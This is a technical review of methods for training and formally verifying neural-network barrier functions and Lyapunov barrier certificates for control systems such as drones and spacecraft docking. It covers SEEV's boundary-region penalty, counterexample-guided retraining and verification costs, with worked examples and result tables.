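Strictly, the relevant samples are those in a boundary region. Testing for that would take a linear program per activation pattern, so Zhang and colleagues instead keep every sample with |b(x)| below a threshold of 1.0. The width of the selected band depends on the scale of b. Multiplying b by 10 leaves the safety boundary unchanged but cuts the width of the band to about a tenth. For the diamond function b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, a threshold of 1.0 would select every state with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1, including the centre of the diamond.

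The comparison itself starts from the neurons' pre-activations, the weighted sums z that ReLU receives. A neuron switches abruptly at z = 0, so the penalty replaces the switch with a sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kz)),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. The number k sets how steep the rise is, and Zhang and colleagues use k = 4. Applying σ to every neuron turns the activation pattern of a state x into a list φ(x) of numbers between 0 and 1. For a group of n samples, the penalty is the average squared difference over all pairs,

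(1/n²) · Σ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖²,

and R is the mean of this quantity over the groups.

Without the smoothing, φ would contain only zeros and ones, and ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² would be the number of neurons that are on at one state and off at the other. If three neurons differ, any path along the boundary from x to y must switch at least those three. If neurons switch one at a time, the path goes through at least four activation regions, and each additional differing neuron raises this minimum by one.

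The reverse does not hold, because a neuron in a deeper layer can switch on and off again between two samples, which adds regions without making the samples' patterns differ. Regions that contain no sample also don't affect the penalty. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 samples for the six-variable spacecraft problem, where an unpenalised network can have more than 6,000 boundary regions. Many of those regions therefore probably held no sample.

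A program can compute the pairwise sum without comparing every pair. The average squared difference over all pairs equals twice the variance of φ within the group, which can be computed from the group's mean in one pass. Training therefore pulls each sample's smoothed pattern towards its group's average.

### Why the samples are grouped first

Zhang and colleagues say only that grouping avoids "potential pitfalls" of enforcing similarity along the entire boundary. The diamond shows the main one. Each of its four edges has its own activation pattern. Adjacent edges differ in two neurons and opposite edges in four. If each edge has the same number of samples and all of them form a single group, the average squared difference without smoothing is (0 + 2 + 4 + 2)/4 = 2. Training could reduce this to zero only by giving every boundary sample the same pattern. The network would then be a single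 affine function at all those samples, with a straight line as its boundary, and a straight line cannot enclose a bounded set. A closed boundary made of flat pieces needs at least three pieces in the plane and at least n + 1 with n state variables.

With one group per edge, the diamond's four necessary bends add nothing to the penalty, which is already zero, so training would remove only extra bends. With two groups, one for the upper edges and one for the lower, the penalty would be 1, and training would push towards straightening the top and bottom corners.

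The result therefore depends on how well the groups match the sides that the boundary needs. Zhang and colleagues use five groups for both the drone and the spacecraft. They describe the grouping method only as unsupervised learning, and they do not report testing other numbers of groups.

### What the penalty charges for a single neuron

The smooth penalty only approximates differences in the activation pattern. For one neuron and two samples at k = 4, pre-activations of 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.881 and 0.119, and the squared difference is 0.58. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs and values of k.

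| Pre-activations | On/off patterns | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | differ | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | differ | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 and 2.0 | agree | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

An exact comparison would give 1 for each of the first two pairs and 0 for the third. At k = 4, the penalty for the pair 0.1 and −0.1 is only 0.04, although a kink lies between the samples. The penalty for 0.1 and 2.0 is 0.16, although both samples are on the same side of the kink. The penalty is therefore only a rough proxy for the region count when neurons are close to switching.

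The proxy is worse at k = 1, where the penalty for the pair 0.1 and 2.0 is twice the penalty for 0.5 and −0.5. Training would then focus more on a pair whose signs agree than on one whose signs differ. Raising k brings the penalties closer to the exact ones.

Penalising pre-activations of 0.1 and 2.0 is not entirely a fault, because training can reduce the penalty by raising the smaller one, which moves the kink further from the sample and possibly off the boundary.

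Rescaling a neuron's weights can also lower the penalty without removing any regions. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 0.2 and its outgoing weights by 5, the network still computes the same function, with the same kinks and boundary regions, because ReLU scales with its input. But pre-activations of 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.1 and −0.1, and the penalty falls from 0.58 to 0.04. Nothing in the loss discourages this. How much it happens in training is an empirical question, so the measured region counts matter more than the value of the penalty.

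### Region counts and coverage

Zhang and colleagues trained drone and spacecraft networks with penalty weights of 0, 1, 10 and 50 and counted the boundary regions. They also measured coverage, the share of permitted states on which b is non-negative. Coverage would fall if the penalty simplified the boundary by excluding permitted states. The last column gives the coverage at weight 50 divided by the coverage without the penalty.

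| Problem | Hidden layers | Regions, no penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 50 | Coverage, no penalty | Relative coverage, weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2 of 8 | 26 | 25 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 89.46% | 1.006 |
| Drone | 2 of 16 | 116 | 119 | 111 | 98 | 83.74% | 1.055 |
| Drone | 4 of 8 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 13 | 91.94% | 0.937 |
| Drone | 4 of 16 | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 | 87.81% | 1.038 |
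| Spacecraft | 2 of 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 | 98.58% | 1 |
| Spacecraft | 4 of 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 | 98.64% | 1 |
| Spacecraft | 2 of 16 | not available | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 | not available | not available |

The spacecraft results are strong. At a penalty weight of 50, the count fell from 2,868 to 418 for the smaller network and by a factor of ten, from 6,371 to 627, for the four-layer network. The paper's text gives the four-layer network's unpenalised count as 6,218, but its table lists that as the count at weight 1, an error that hardly changes the result.

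The effect is weaker on the drone. At weight 50 the counts fell by 16% to 68%, but at weight 1 two of the four rose, from 116 to 119 and from 156 to 170. Changes this small may be due to chance. Some counts are fractions, such as 13.3, which suggests they are averages over several runs, but the table does not show how much the runs varied.

Coverage on the drone sometimes fell and sometimes rose. It fell most with four layers of 8 neurons, from about 92% to 86%, as the number of regions fell from 40 to 13. With two layers of 16 neurons, it rose from about 84% to 88%.

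For the spacecraft, the relative coverage is 1 at every weight. This is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive, because b already covered more than 98% of the permitted states. A barrier function that left out 50% more permitted states than b would still have a relative coverage of 0.993.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the penalty helps most in networks with more layers. In the table, the count for spacecraft networks with 8 neurons per layer fell by a factor of 6.9 with two layers and 10.2 with four. The reduction was also larger in deeper drone networks at both widths.

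The table also allows a comparison of network shapes, which the paper does not make. Two layers of 16 and four layers of 8 both have 32 neurons. On the spacecraft at penalty weight 50, the wide network had 13,930 boundary regions and the narrow one had 627, a factor of 22. Raising the weight from 1 to 50 on the wide network reduced its count by a factor of only 15. On the drone, the narrow network had fewer regions and better coverage than the wide one even without a penalty. Two problems are too few for a general rule, but someone who wants fewer regions could try a different network shape as well as a penalty.

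The table has no unpenalised entry for the wide spacecraft network. Zhang and colleagues say that verification timed out because the network had so many boundary regions. The penalty may have allowed verification to finish, though slowly. The table doesn't give this network's coverage at any penalty weight, so we cannot tell how much the penalty shrank the set of permitted states.

### The steepness k and the other weights

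A separate experiment varied the settings one at a time on the spacecraft network with four layers of 8 neurons. It used three random seeds per setting and a penalty weight of 10. These are the results for k.

| k | Runs that gave a valid barrier function | Average epoch of the first valid one | Average boundary regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 18 | 3,842 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 15.7 | 3,523 |
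| 4 | 3 of 3 | 17 | 3,265 |
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 10 | 1,984 |

The count falls as k rises, as the single-neuron example suggests. At k = 8 it is 39% lower than at k = 4, but only one of three runs succeeded. The averages appear to include only successful runs, so the figure of 1,984 comes from a single network.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to exploding gradients, because k appears in the exponent of the sigmoid. That explanation seems incomplete. The slope of σ is never more than k/4, so moving from k = 4 to k = 8 only doubles the steepest slope. Evaluating e^(−kz) directly can cause overflow when z is very negative, which could crash a run, but the paper does not give that much detail.

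Whatever the cause, if one run in three succeeds, a valid network takes three training runs on average. Runs that crash before reaching the verifier waste only training time. Every run succeeded at k = 4, the value Zhang and colleagues kept.

Training works only if the correctness weight is large enough. At weights of 1 and 10, no run produced a valid barrier function, because b failed to separate the safe samples from the unsafe ones. At 100 and 200, all three runs succeeded. The paper's list of settings gives this weight as 1.0, with another factor of 100 inside the correctness term, so the ablation presumably refers to the product of the two. Copying the 1.0 without the inner factor would give the failing configuration.

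The feasibility weight matters less. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 each gave three successful runs and between 3,254 and 3,352 regions. At a weight of 8, two of three runs succeeded, and they took 29.5 epochs on average instead of about 17.

Doubling the correctness weight from 100 to 200 lowered the region count from 3,265 to 2,922, although the correctness term does not involve activation patterns. A 10% difference between two settings is therefore weak evidence about the penalty's effect, but the tenfold reduction at a penalty weight of 50 is much larger than that.

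Zhang and colleagues also write that the region penalty benefits convergence, but they do not report success rates by penalty weight. Their experiments on counterexample training do not provide this comparison either. Those experiments used the Darboux and eight-variable systems, and the list of settings gives no number of groups, k or threshold for either system, so the region penalty was apparently switched off. If the penalty was off, something else in the training must explain why the Darboux networks had far fewer regions in *SEEV* than in 2023.

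### How much verification time the penalty saves

In the abstract of *SEEV*, Zhang and colleagues attribute a large gain in verification efficiency to the whole framework, which includes both the penalty and a new verifier. The runtime table compares different verifiers on the same network, and no table times the same verifier on networks trained with and without the penalty. The region counts of the timed networks also don't match those in the penalty experiment, and the paper does not state which penalty weight was used to train the timed networks.

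For a spacecraft network with four layers of 8 neurons and 4,918 boundary regions, the verifier took 45.8 seconds to find and check the regions, not counting the hinges, or 9.3 milliseconds per region. If the time per region stayed the same, a rough estimate for the same work would be 59 seconds for the unpenalised network, which has 6,371 regions, and 6 seconds for the penalised one, which has 627.

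| Spacecraft network | Penalty weight | Boundary regions | Estimated time for the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 8 | none | 6,371 | 59 s |
| 4 layers of 8 | 10 | 3,055 | 28 s |
| 4 layers of 8 | 50 | 627 | 6 s |
| 2 layers of 16 | 1 | 204,175 | 32 min |
| 2 layers of 16 | 50 | 13,930 | 2 min |

On the four-layer spacecraft network, the penalty gave an estimated tenfold saving, while the new verifier was five times as fast as the old one. The verifier made more difference on the drone network with four layers of 16 neurons, where it was 56 times as fast and the penalty reduced the number of regions by a factor of 2.4. That network already took only 0.65 seconds to verify, so the penalty could save little time.

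A saving of 53 seconds is modest for a single check at the end of training, but it adds up when training calls the verifier repeatedly to collect counterexamples, as SEEV's does. Grouping the samples and computing the penalty reduce the net saving, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how long these steps take.

How much the penalty speeds up verification also depends on the verifier. The grid-based method of 2023 might gain little, judging by its Darboux times. The method of Ren and colleagues, which works along the boundary, should gain more, but they did not test it on networks trained with a region penalty.

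### Fitting the pieces by optimisation

*ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2026) raises a different objection, that SEEV "still depends on nonconvex training". In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global one, and a solver can find it reliably. A neural network's loss lacks this property, so gradient descent may settle on a poor network even when a valid barrier function exists. The region penalty adds another nonconvex term. The correctness weights that failed on all three seeds show how sensitive such training can be.

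Samanipour and Poonawala choose the network's affine pieces directly instead of its weights. They first fix a controller and train a small ReLU network to imitate the resulting closed-loop dynamics. The ReLU network's activation regions divide the state space into cells, and on each cell the imitated dynamics are affine, x′ = Ax + a. The barrier function has its own affine formula on each cell, b(x) = s·x + t, with s and t unknown.

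For a fixed number α, the barrier condition on a cell is then

s·(Ax + a) + α(s·x + t) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is affine in x, so if it is non-negative at every corner of the cell, it is non-negative throughout. This reduces a condition on infinitely many states to a short list of inequalities. The inequalities are also linear in s and t, so a linear program can find the whole barrier function at once. Further constraints make the formulas of adjoining cells agree at shared corners, and push b below zero at the edge of the domain and above zero inside it. The program may relax the constraints on the sign of b, with a penalty for doing so. If it has to relax one at the edge of the domain, the result is not a certificate, and the method divides the cells involved and tries again.

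As a one-variable example, let x′ = −x on the interval from −1 to 1, with one cell on each side of zero and α = 1. The unknowns are the three values b(−1), b(0) and b(1). At x = 1 the state moves left at speed 1, so b′ = b(0) − b(1), and the barrier condition b′ + b(1) ≥ 0 reduces to b(0) ≥ 0. The left side gives the same result. The values b(0) = 1 and b(±1) = −0.1 satisfy all the conditions, and the certified set is |x| ≤ 0.91.

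The program stays linear only because α is fixed. If the solver also had to choose α, the condition would contain the product of two unknowns, α and b. But α affects how large a set the program finds. Samanipour and Poonawala (2025), in *Replacing K-infinity Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design*, solve the program for several values of α and take the union of the resulting sets. A trajectory that starts in one of the sets stays in it, and so stays in the union. The barrier function of the union is the largest of the individual barrier functions at each state.

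They also argue that nothing is lost by replacing a complicated function α(b) with one made of two straight lines, steep for positive b and shallow for negative b. The 2025 proof has a gap, because a function such as √b rises more steeply near zero than any straight line. The 2026 paper closes this gap by adding a condition on the slope of α at zero.

These steps certify only the imitated dynamics, so the method must still check the real ones. For each flat piece of the boundary, it uses Farkas' lemma to test whether some permitted input keeps b from falling at every state. When a piece fails, the method measures the imitation's error at the counterexample, allows for an error of that size in the affected cell, and solves the linear program again.

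| System | State variables | Finding the barrier function (s) | Verification (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 34 | 12 | 46 |
| Polynomial benchmark | 2 | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 1,349 | 117 | 1,466 |

Verification takes up only 8% of the total time for the cart and pole. Most of the time now goes to searching for the barrier function, which took 40 times as long with four variables as with two on the pendulum. Samanipour and Poonawala compare their total of 80 seconds with more than 315 seconds for verifying a network with two layers of 256 neurons. However, the 315 seconds were measured with the 2023 verifier on the Darboux system, not on the polynomial system in their own test, and SEEV's verifier needed only 2.5 seconds for a Darboux network of that size. Their 80 seconds include finding the barrier function, whereas SEEV's 2.5 seconds exclude training.

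Their final check relies on general-purpose nonlinear solvers, which can stop at a local minimum and miss a violation. Ren and colleagues raise the same concern about the 2023 verifier. The check also tests each flat piece separately with the input left free, so it does not establish that one input works for all the pieces that meet at a hinge. With inputs limited to |u| ≤ 6, every edge of the diamond would pass, yet no input is safe at the corner (0, 1). The linear program would not produce the diamond, because it holds the controller fixed. But that protection applies to the imitated dynamics, and the check is needed because the real dynamics differ.

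Another method needs no model of the system. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) starts from recorded single steps of a discrete-time system. It uses the sampled states as the corners of a triangular mesh and solves for the barrier function's values at those corners. The size of each triangle and a known limit on how fast the dynamics can vary between states give an error margin. If the barrier condition holds at the corners by at least that margin, it holds everywhere in the triangle. A valid solution therefore serves as the proof, without a separate verifier call.

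This problem is still nonconvex because the barrier condition multiplies the barrier values by a factor γ for each triangle, which plays a role similar to α, and the solver chooses both together. Strong and colleagues handle this product by improving a current guess in small steps. At each step, they replace the product of the changes in γ and the barrier function W, δγ·δW, with the bound ½(δγ² + δW²), which makes the step a convex problem. The objective never gets worse between steps, and the process converges to a local minimum. This is a stronger guarantee than gradient descent usually offers, but the method can still miss a valid barrier function when one exists.

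The margin also limits the method to sets whose boundary states all move strictly inwards, so it cannot certify a safe set if any boundary state stays on the boundary.

All the tests had two state variables, and a single step typically took between 1 and 110 seconds. On a nonlinear system with 10,201 samples, the method found a valid barrier function after 12 steps and spent 66 more enlarging the safe set. On a linear system with 441 samples, it found one after 34 steps and spent another 9,966 on the enlargement, which would take nearly three hours at one second per step. The number of samples is probably a tighter limit than the running time, since the grid spacing used for the nonlinear system would require about a million samples with three variables. Strong and colleagues also tested adding samples only where the mesh needs them, but on the linear system this took 453 samples, slightly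 more than the 441 in the uniform grid.

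## Retraining barrier functions on a verifier's counterexamples

Counterexample-guided retraining aims to produce a network that passes verification by training on the states where earlier versions failed. This usually takes several verifier calls, and the region penalty is meant to reduce the computation each call needs.

### From a single check to a loop

The method behind the first neural barrier certificates of 2020 trained a network on a large fixed sample and then verified it once, according to *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020). If the check failed, training began again on the same sample, without adding the verifier's counterexamples.

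Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained a controller and a barrier function b together for a car that has to follow a straight path, using a grid of 65,536 states. At first the loss required only that b not decrease in a narrow band around the safety boundary, and verification failed. They then required its derivative b′ to be at least 0.01 in that band, and the retrained network passed. Such a margin applies along the whole boundary, even if the network fails in only one small part of it, and larger margins slow training.

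Peruffo and colleagues instead retrained on the counterexamples. They started with only 500 or 1,000 random states and verified the barrier function with an SMT solver, a program that either finds a state satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exists. Because a single state gives little information for training, they generated random points around each counterexample, moved them in the direction that made the violation worse, and added all these points to the training data.

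The loop solved eight test problems in at most eight rounds each. On an obstacle-avoidance problem, training took 20 seconds with 500 initial samples, while the earlier method took 3,165 seconds with about two million. Much of the gain probably comes from the small initial sample and a different type of network, whose neurons compute polynomials that the solver can handle easily. Peruffo and colleagues credit the small sample and its gradual extension with counterexamples, but no counterexample entered the training data on this problem, because the first network passed in each of 100 repeated runs. The same is true of their Darboux problem.

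In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), Wang, Knoedler and colleagues replaced the SMT solver with branch and bound. Every 20 epochs, their verifier divides the state space into boxes and tests each one by bound propagation. It splits the boxes that fail until they reach a minimum size, then adds to the training data the centre of every box that still fails. Some of these centres may satisfy the condition, since the bounds can be too loose, but unnecessary training samples cannot make an unsafe network pass verification.

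On an inverted pendulum, with a network of 36 neurons, this loop produced a verified barrier function in 1,214 seconds. A loop with an SMT solver and the same loss had not produced one after 100 rounds and 5,312 seconds. Calls took about the same time in both loops, 16.2 seconds with branch and bound and 14.7 with the SMT solver. But branch and bound took 0.004 seconds per counterexample and the SMT solver took 1.34, or roughly 4,000 counterexamples per call against 11. Wang and colleagues' loop probably succeeded because each call supplied more data, since its calls were no faster.

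### SEEV's loop

In *SEEV*, Zhang and colleagues start with 5,000 sample states for the Darboux system and 50,000 for the eight-variable system. After each epoch, they call the verifier only if the barrier function b has the right sign at a set of representative states. Training stops when a network passes verification, or after 50 epochs.

The sign test avoids exact checks of networks that are obviously wrong. It also supplies the two states of opposite sign that the verifier's bisection starts from.

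A verifier call that finds a counterexample may take nearly as long as one that succeeds. SEEV's verifier lists all the boundary regions before it checks any of them, so it does the full search even if the first region it checks is faulty. Peruffo and colleagues save some work by first testing the signs of b in the starting and forbidden regions. If that test finds a counterexample, their verifier skips the much harder condition on b′.

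### How a counterexample enters the loss

The verifier can return three kinds of counterexample, and the diamond function b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| can illustrate each of them.

The simplest counterexample is a forbidden state inside the set that b marks as safe. The diamond has no such state, because it lies well inside the permitted disc of radius 3. If the disc had a radius of 0.9, the corner (1, 0) would be forbidden and the verifier could return it. The verifier looks for these states on the safety boundary, where b(x) = 0, so the new state adds ε to the correctness term's sum of max(0, ε + b(x)) over forbidden states. Training lowers b at that state until b reaches −ε, which pulls the boundary inwards.

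A failure inside a region is a boundary state where no permitted input keeps b from falling. If the actuator allows only |u| ≤ 4, one example is the state (0.1, 0.9) on the diamond's upper right edge, where b′ = −u − 4.5 and even the best input, u = −4, gives b′ = −0.5. The slack in the feasibility term F measures this shortfall of 0.5. However, the published safety-filter problem behind F omits the input limits. As written, it allows u = −4.5 with no slack, so F would contain only the squared distance from the nominal input.

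A failure at a hinge is harder to capture in the loss. One example is the diamond's top corner (0, 1), where no input is safe for both edges. At a kink, F uses a subgradient, which is a single slope from the range that the kink allows. At exactly (0, 1), the contributions of neurons 1 and 2 cancel, which leaves b′ = −5 for every u and a slack of 5. But a solver might return (10⁻⁹, 1) instead, because it works with rounded numbers. Only the right edge's formula applies at that point, and an input just below −5 satisfies it. The slack is therefore zero, and the loss does not include the violation even though the counterexample is in the training data.

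The experiment in *SEEV* provides no separate evidence about hinges because neither of its two systems has a control input. Ren and colleagues proved that in such systems, any failure at a hinge also shows up in one of the adjoining regions. Without an input, F also reduces to max(0, −b′(x)), the rate at which b falls.

Adding one state to 5,000 samples can still affect training noticeably. Both C and this simplified F are zero at every sample that already meets its conditions, so late in training a few failing states can supply most of the gradient. A counterexample also stays in the data after the boundary has moved away from it, and F still penalises any fall in b there.

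### Success rates with and without counterexamples

Zhang and colleagues trained four network sizes on each system, with three random seeds per size. The last column gives the earliest epoch at which any of the three runs with counterexamples passed.

| System | Hidden layers | Passed without counterexamples | Passed with counterexamples | Earliest pass (epoch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 38 |
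| Darboux | 2 of 16 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 10 |
| Darboux | 4 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 43 |
| Darboux | 4 of 16 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 26 |
| Eight-variable | 2 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15 |
| Eight-variable | 2 of 16 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 19 |
| Eight-variable | 4 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | none |
| Eight-variable | 4 of 16 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 13 |

In total, 12 of 24 runs with counterexamples passed, compared with 1 of 24 without. If counterexamples made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The ranking of the individual sizes is much less certain because each had only three runs.

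Some of the failed runs might have passed if the limit had been higher than 50 epochs. On Darboux, the network with two layers of 8 neurons passed with every seed, but never before epoch 38.

Networks with four layers of 8 neurons did worst, passing in one of six runs, while those with two layers of 16 passed in three of six. In the region-penalty experiments, the four-layer networks had far fewer boundary regions than the two-layer ones. A shape that is quick to verify may therefore be harder to train, although six runs per shape are too few to establish this.

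The design may also exaggerate the benefit of counterexamples. A run with counterexamples can call the verifier up to 50 times and stops as soon as the network passes. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they also verified the other runs after each epoch or only at the end. If they did so only at the end, a network that was valid at epoch 20 but no longer valid at the end would count as a failure.

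These results concern how likely a barrier function is to pass verification, not how much computation each verifier call takes. Retraining on a counterexample moves the boundary or changes how b behaves near it, but nothing in the procedure reduces the number of boundary regions.

A fast verifier, however, makes the retraining loop practical. On the eight-variable system, the earliest that a network with four layers of 16 neurons passed verification was epoch 13, after at most 13 verifier calls. SEEV's verifier took 22.4 seconds on a network of that size, so 13 calls would take just under five minutes. The 2023 verifier timed out on a single call.

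A verifier can also prolong the retraining loop by reaching no verdict on valid networks. Of the 17 valid barrier functions in tests by Ren and colleagues, the 2023 verifier passed five, reached no verdict on nine and crashed on three. A loop that treated "no verdict" as a failure would have retrained those nine networks unnecessarily. Ren and colleagues did not test SEEV's verifier, which uses the same underlying condition.

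### The total cost of a loop

If a run has R rounds, and round i takes tᵢ seconds of training and vᵢ seconds of verification, its total cost is

T = (t₁ + v₁) + (t₂ + v₂) + … + (t_R + v_R).

Reducing the computation per verifier call lowers only the v terms. How much this helps depends on their share of the total, which varied widely in Peruffo and colleagues' experiments. The hybrid problem in the table switches between two sets of dynamics.

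| Problem | State variables | Rounds | Training, all rounds (s) | Verification, all rounds (s) | Share of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 1 | 27.2 | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Hybrid | 2 | 8 | 8.97 | 15.51 | 63% |
| Six-variable | 6 | 2 | 74.92 | 1.30 | 2% |
| Eight-variable | 8 | 2 | 95.83 | 74.62 | 44% |

Verification took almost none of the time on Darboux, but 44% of it on the eight-variable system, even though that system's barrier function was very simple. Its two neurons had first-order activations, so the whole network was an affine function. A ReLU network with thousands of boundary regions is much harder to verify.

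The number of rounds can also vary with the random start alone. In 100 runs on the hybrid problem, the loop took between 1 and 10 rounds.

A training method that halves the time per verifier call can therefore increase the total time if it also adds rounds. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. In both cases, the method with faster calls needs six rounds instead of four.

| Invented case | Rounds | Training per round (s) | Verification per round (s) | Total (s) |
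|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow training, ordinary calls | 4 | 60 | 30 | 360 |
| Slow training, cheaper calls | 6 | 60 | 15 | 450 |
| Slow verification, ordinary calls | 4 | 5 | 300 | 1,220 |
| Slow verification, cheaper calls | 6 | 5 | 150 | 930 |

When training is slow, the two extra rounds add more time than the faster verifier calls save. Even if the calls took no time, six rounds of training would take 360 seconds, the same as the original total. The faster calls reduce the total by about a quarter when verification is slow, despite the extra rounds.

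The sum covers a single run, but some runs never produce a valid network. At SEEV's overall success rates, a valid barrier function takes two runs on average with counterexamples and 24 without. A run with counterexamples could therefore use up to 12 times as much compute as one without, and getting a valid function would still take no more compute in total.

Suppose every run lasts 50 epochs, the loop calls the verifier after each epoch, and a run without counterexamples calls it once at the end. The loop then takes less total time if each call takes less time than about 14 epochs of training. This estimate is rough because the figure of 24 runs comes from a single success.

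### Combining the loop with the region penalty

The region penalty and counterexamples could complement each other, and *SEEV* presents them as parts of one framework. But its hyperparameter table lists no penalty settings for the Darboux and eight-variable systems, so their success rates don't show how well the two techniques work together. Zhang and colleagues did use the penalty in the spacecraft experiments and report how many runs passed, but they don't state whether those runs also added counterexamples.

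The two techniques could also work against each other. Correcting a counterexample may require a new bend in the boundary, which the penalty discourages, so a penalised network might need more rounds. To find out, someone would have to train networks for the same system with each technique alone, with both and with neither, and record the number of rounds and the time per call.

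## Retraining a learned controller together with its certificate

In SEEV's experiments with counterexamples, neither system had a control input, so retraining could change only the barrier function. When a neural controller is also trained, retraining can fix a counterexample either by changing the certificate's value at that state or by making the controller steer the system elsewhere. The verifier then has to check both networks together.

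*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) describes an early loop of this kind. A learner adjusts a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and a falsifier searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses such a loop on a controller first trained with reinforcement learning. Its certificate has to prove that the system stays safe and reaches a goal.

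### What a Lyapunov barrier certificate proves

The system moves in discrete time steps, from a state x to the next state f(x, π(x)), where π is the controller. The designer specifies a set of starting states, a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states. A Lyapunov barrier certificate is a function V which proves that every trajectory from a starting state reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe states on the way. Low values of V are good, the reverse of the convention for b. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, V must satisfy three conditions:

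1. V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
2. V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
3. V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.

Along a trajectory, V starts at or below β and falls by at least ε at every step until the trajectory reaches the goal. V never rises to α, so the trajectory never enters an unsafe state. If V has a lower bound m, the trajectory must reach the goal within (β − m)/ε steps.

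The proof establishes that the craft arrives, but its bound on the number of steps can be too loose to be much use. Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, so if V never falls below −10, the bound is 110 million steps. In simulation, most of the controllers they tried docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

The third condition covers only one time step, which keeps the check small. Proving arrival directly would require a copy of the controller for every time step, so a single query would contain 50 or more copies.

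### What the verifier has to check

Marabou, the verifier in this loop, is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks. For each condition, it searches for a state that violates that condition.

The Marabou query for the third condition contains the controller at x, one step of the dynamics, and the certificate at both x and the next state. The controller has two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and the certificate has two of 30, so one query contains 40 + 2 × 60 = 160 hidden neurons. The original benchmark used a controller with two layers of 256 tanh neurons. Mandal and colleagues looked for the smallest networks that let the loop finish in a reasonable time, so part of the reduction in verification work came from using smaller networks, before any retraining.

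They also made the task smaller by filtering. The goal and unsafe sets have simple descriptions, so the program can test for them directly and call the network only for the remaining states. It assigns V = −10 to every goal state and V = 1.2 to every unsafe state. The second condition then holds automatically, so Marabou has one fewer query to solve. The third condition also becomes easier to learn, because a step into the goal always lowers V by a wide margin.

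The network itself can now take any value inside the goal and unsafe sets, so the third query changes slightly. From every state x outside those sets with V(x) ≤ β, the next state must be safe and must either lie in the goal or lower V by at least ε.

### Training the two networks together

The loss has one term for each remaining condition. The first averages max(0, V(x) − β + δ₁) over the sampled starting states. The second averages max(0, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) + ε + δ₂) over the samples where the third condition applies, and has ten times the weight because that condition is harder to satisfy. The small margins δ₁ and δ₂ make training stricter than the proof. The second term penalizes any fall in V smaller than 10⁻⁴ per step, which is a thousand times the fall Marabou checks for.

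In an invented one-variable system, the next state is x + u. At x = 2 the controller outputs u = 0.1, with V(2) = 0.5 and V(2.1) = 0.55, so V rises when it should fall. Training can lower V(2.1), raise V(2), or change u so that the system moves left. It could also push V(2) above β, where the third condition no longer applies. If V were above β everywhere, the certificate would satisfy the third condition but prove nothing. The first loss term prevents this at starting states if the training data contain enough of them.

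In each round, both networks train until the loss is zero on every sample before Marabou runs. If it finds a counterexample, Mandal and colleagues add several points near it to the training data. Adding a single state would be enough to fix that state, since training continues until the loss is zero. But the networks might change only in a tiny area around it, and Marabou could then find another counterexample right beside the first. The nearby points are meant to make the correction smoother and wider. Retraining also uses a learning rate fifty times lower than in the first round, again to avoid overfitting to the counterexamples.

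Mandal and colleagues did not run the loop without the neighbours, so the neighbours' effect is unknown. The best evidence that the neighbours help is indirect. The branch-and-bound loop of Wang, Knoedler and colleagues probably succeeded because each call supplied so many counterexamples.

### Docking a spacecraft

In the case study, a spacecraft moving in two dimensions must dock with another. Its state is two position coordinates and two velocity components, and its thrusters produce up to 1 newton in each direction. The speed limit is about 0.2 metres per second near the target and rises slightly with distance. The limit depends on the lengths of vectors, which Marabou cannot represent exactly, so Mandal and colleagues replace it with a slightly stricter piecewise-linear limit.

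The craft starts at rest in a square centred on the target. The table gives the results for squares that extend 1 to 5 metres from the centre in each direction, with five runs each and a limit of 12 hours per run. Times and rounds are averages over successful runs and cover the whole loop, including training.

| Start square | Passed, unfiltered | Passed, filtered | Time, filtered (s) | Rounds, filtered |
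|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5,077 | 5.6 |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6,890 | 4.8 |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6,645 | 2.5 |
| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | none | none |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | none | none |

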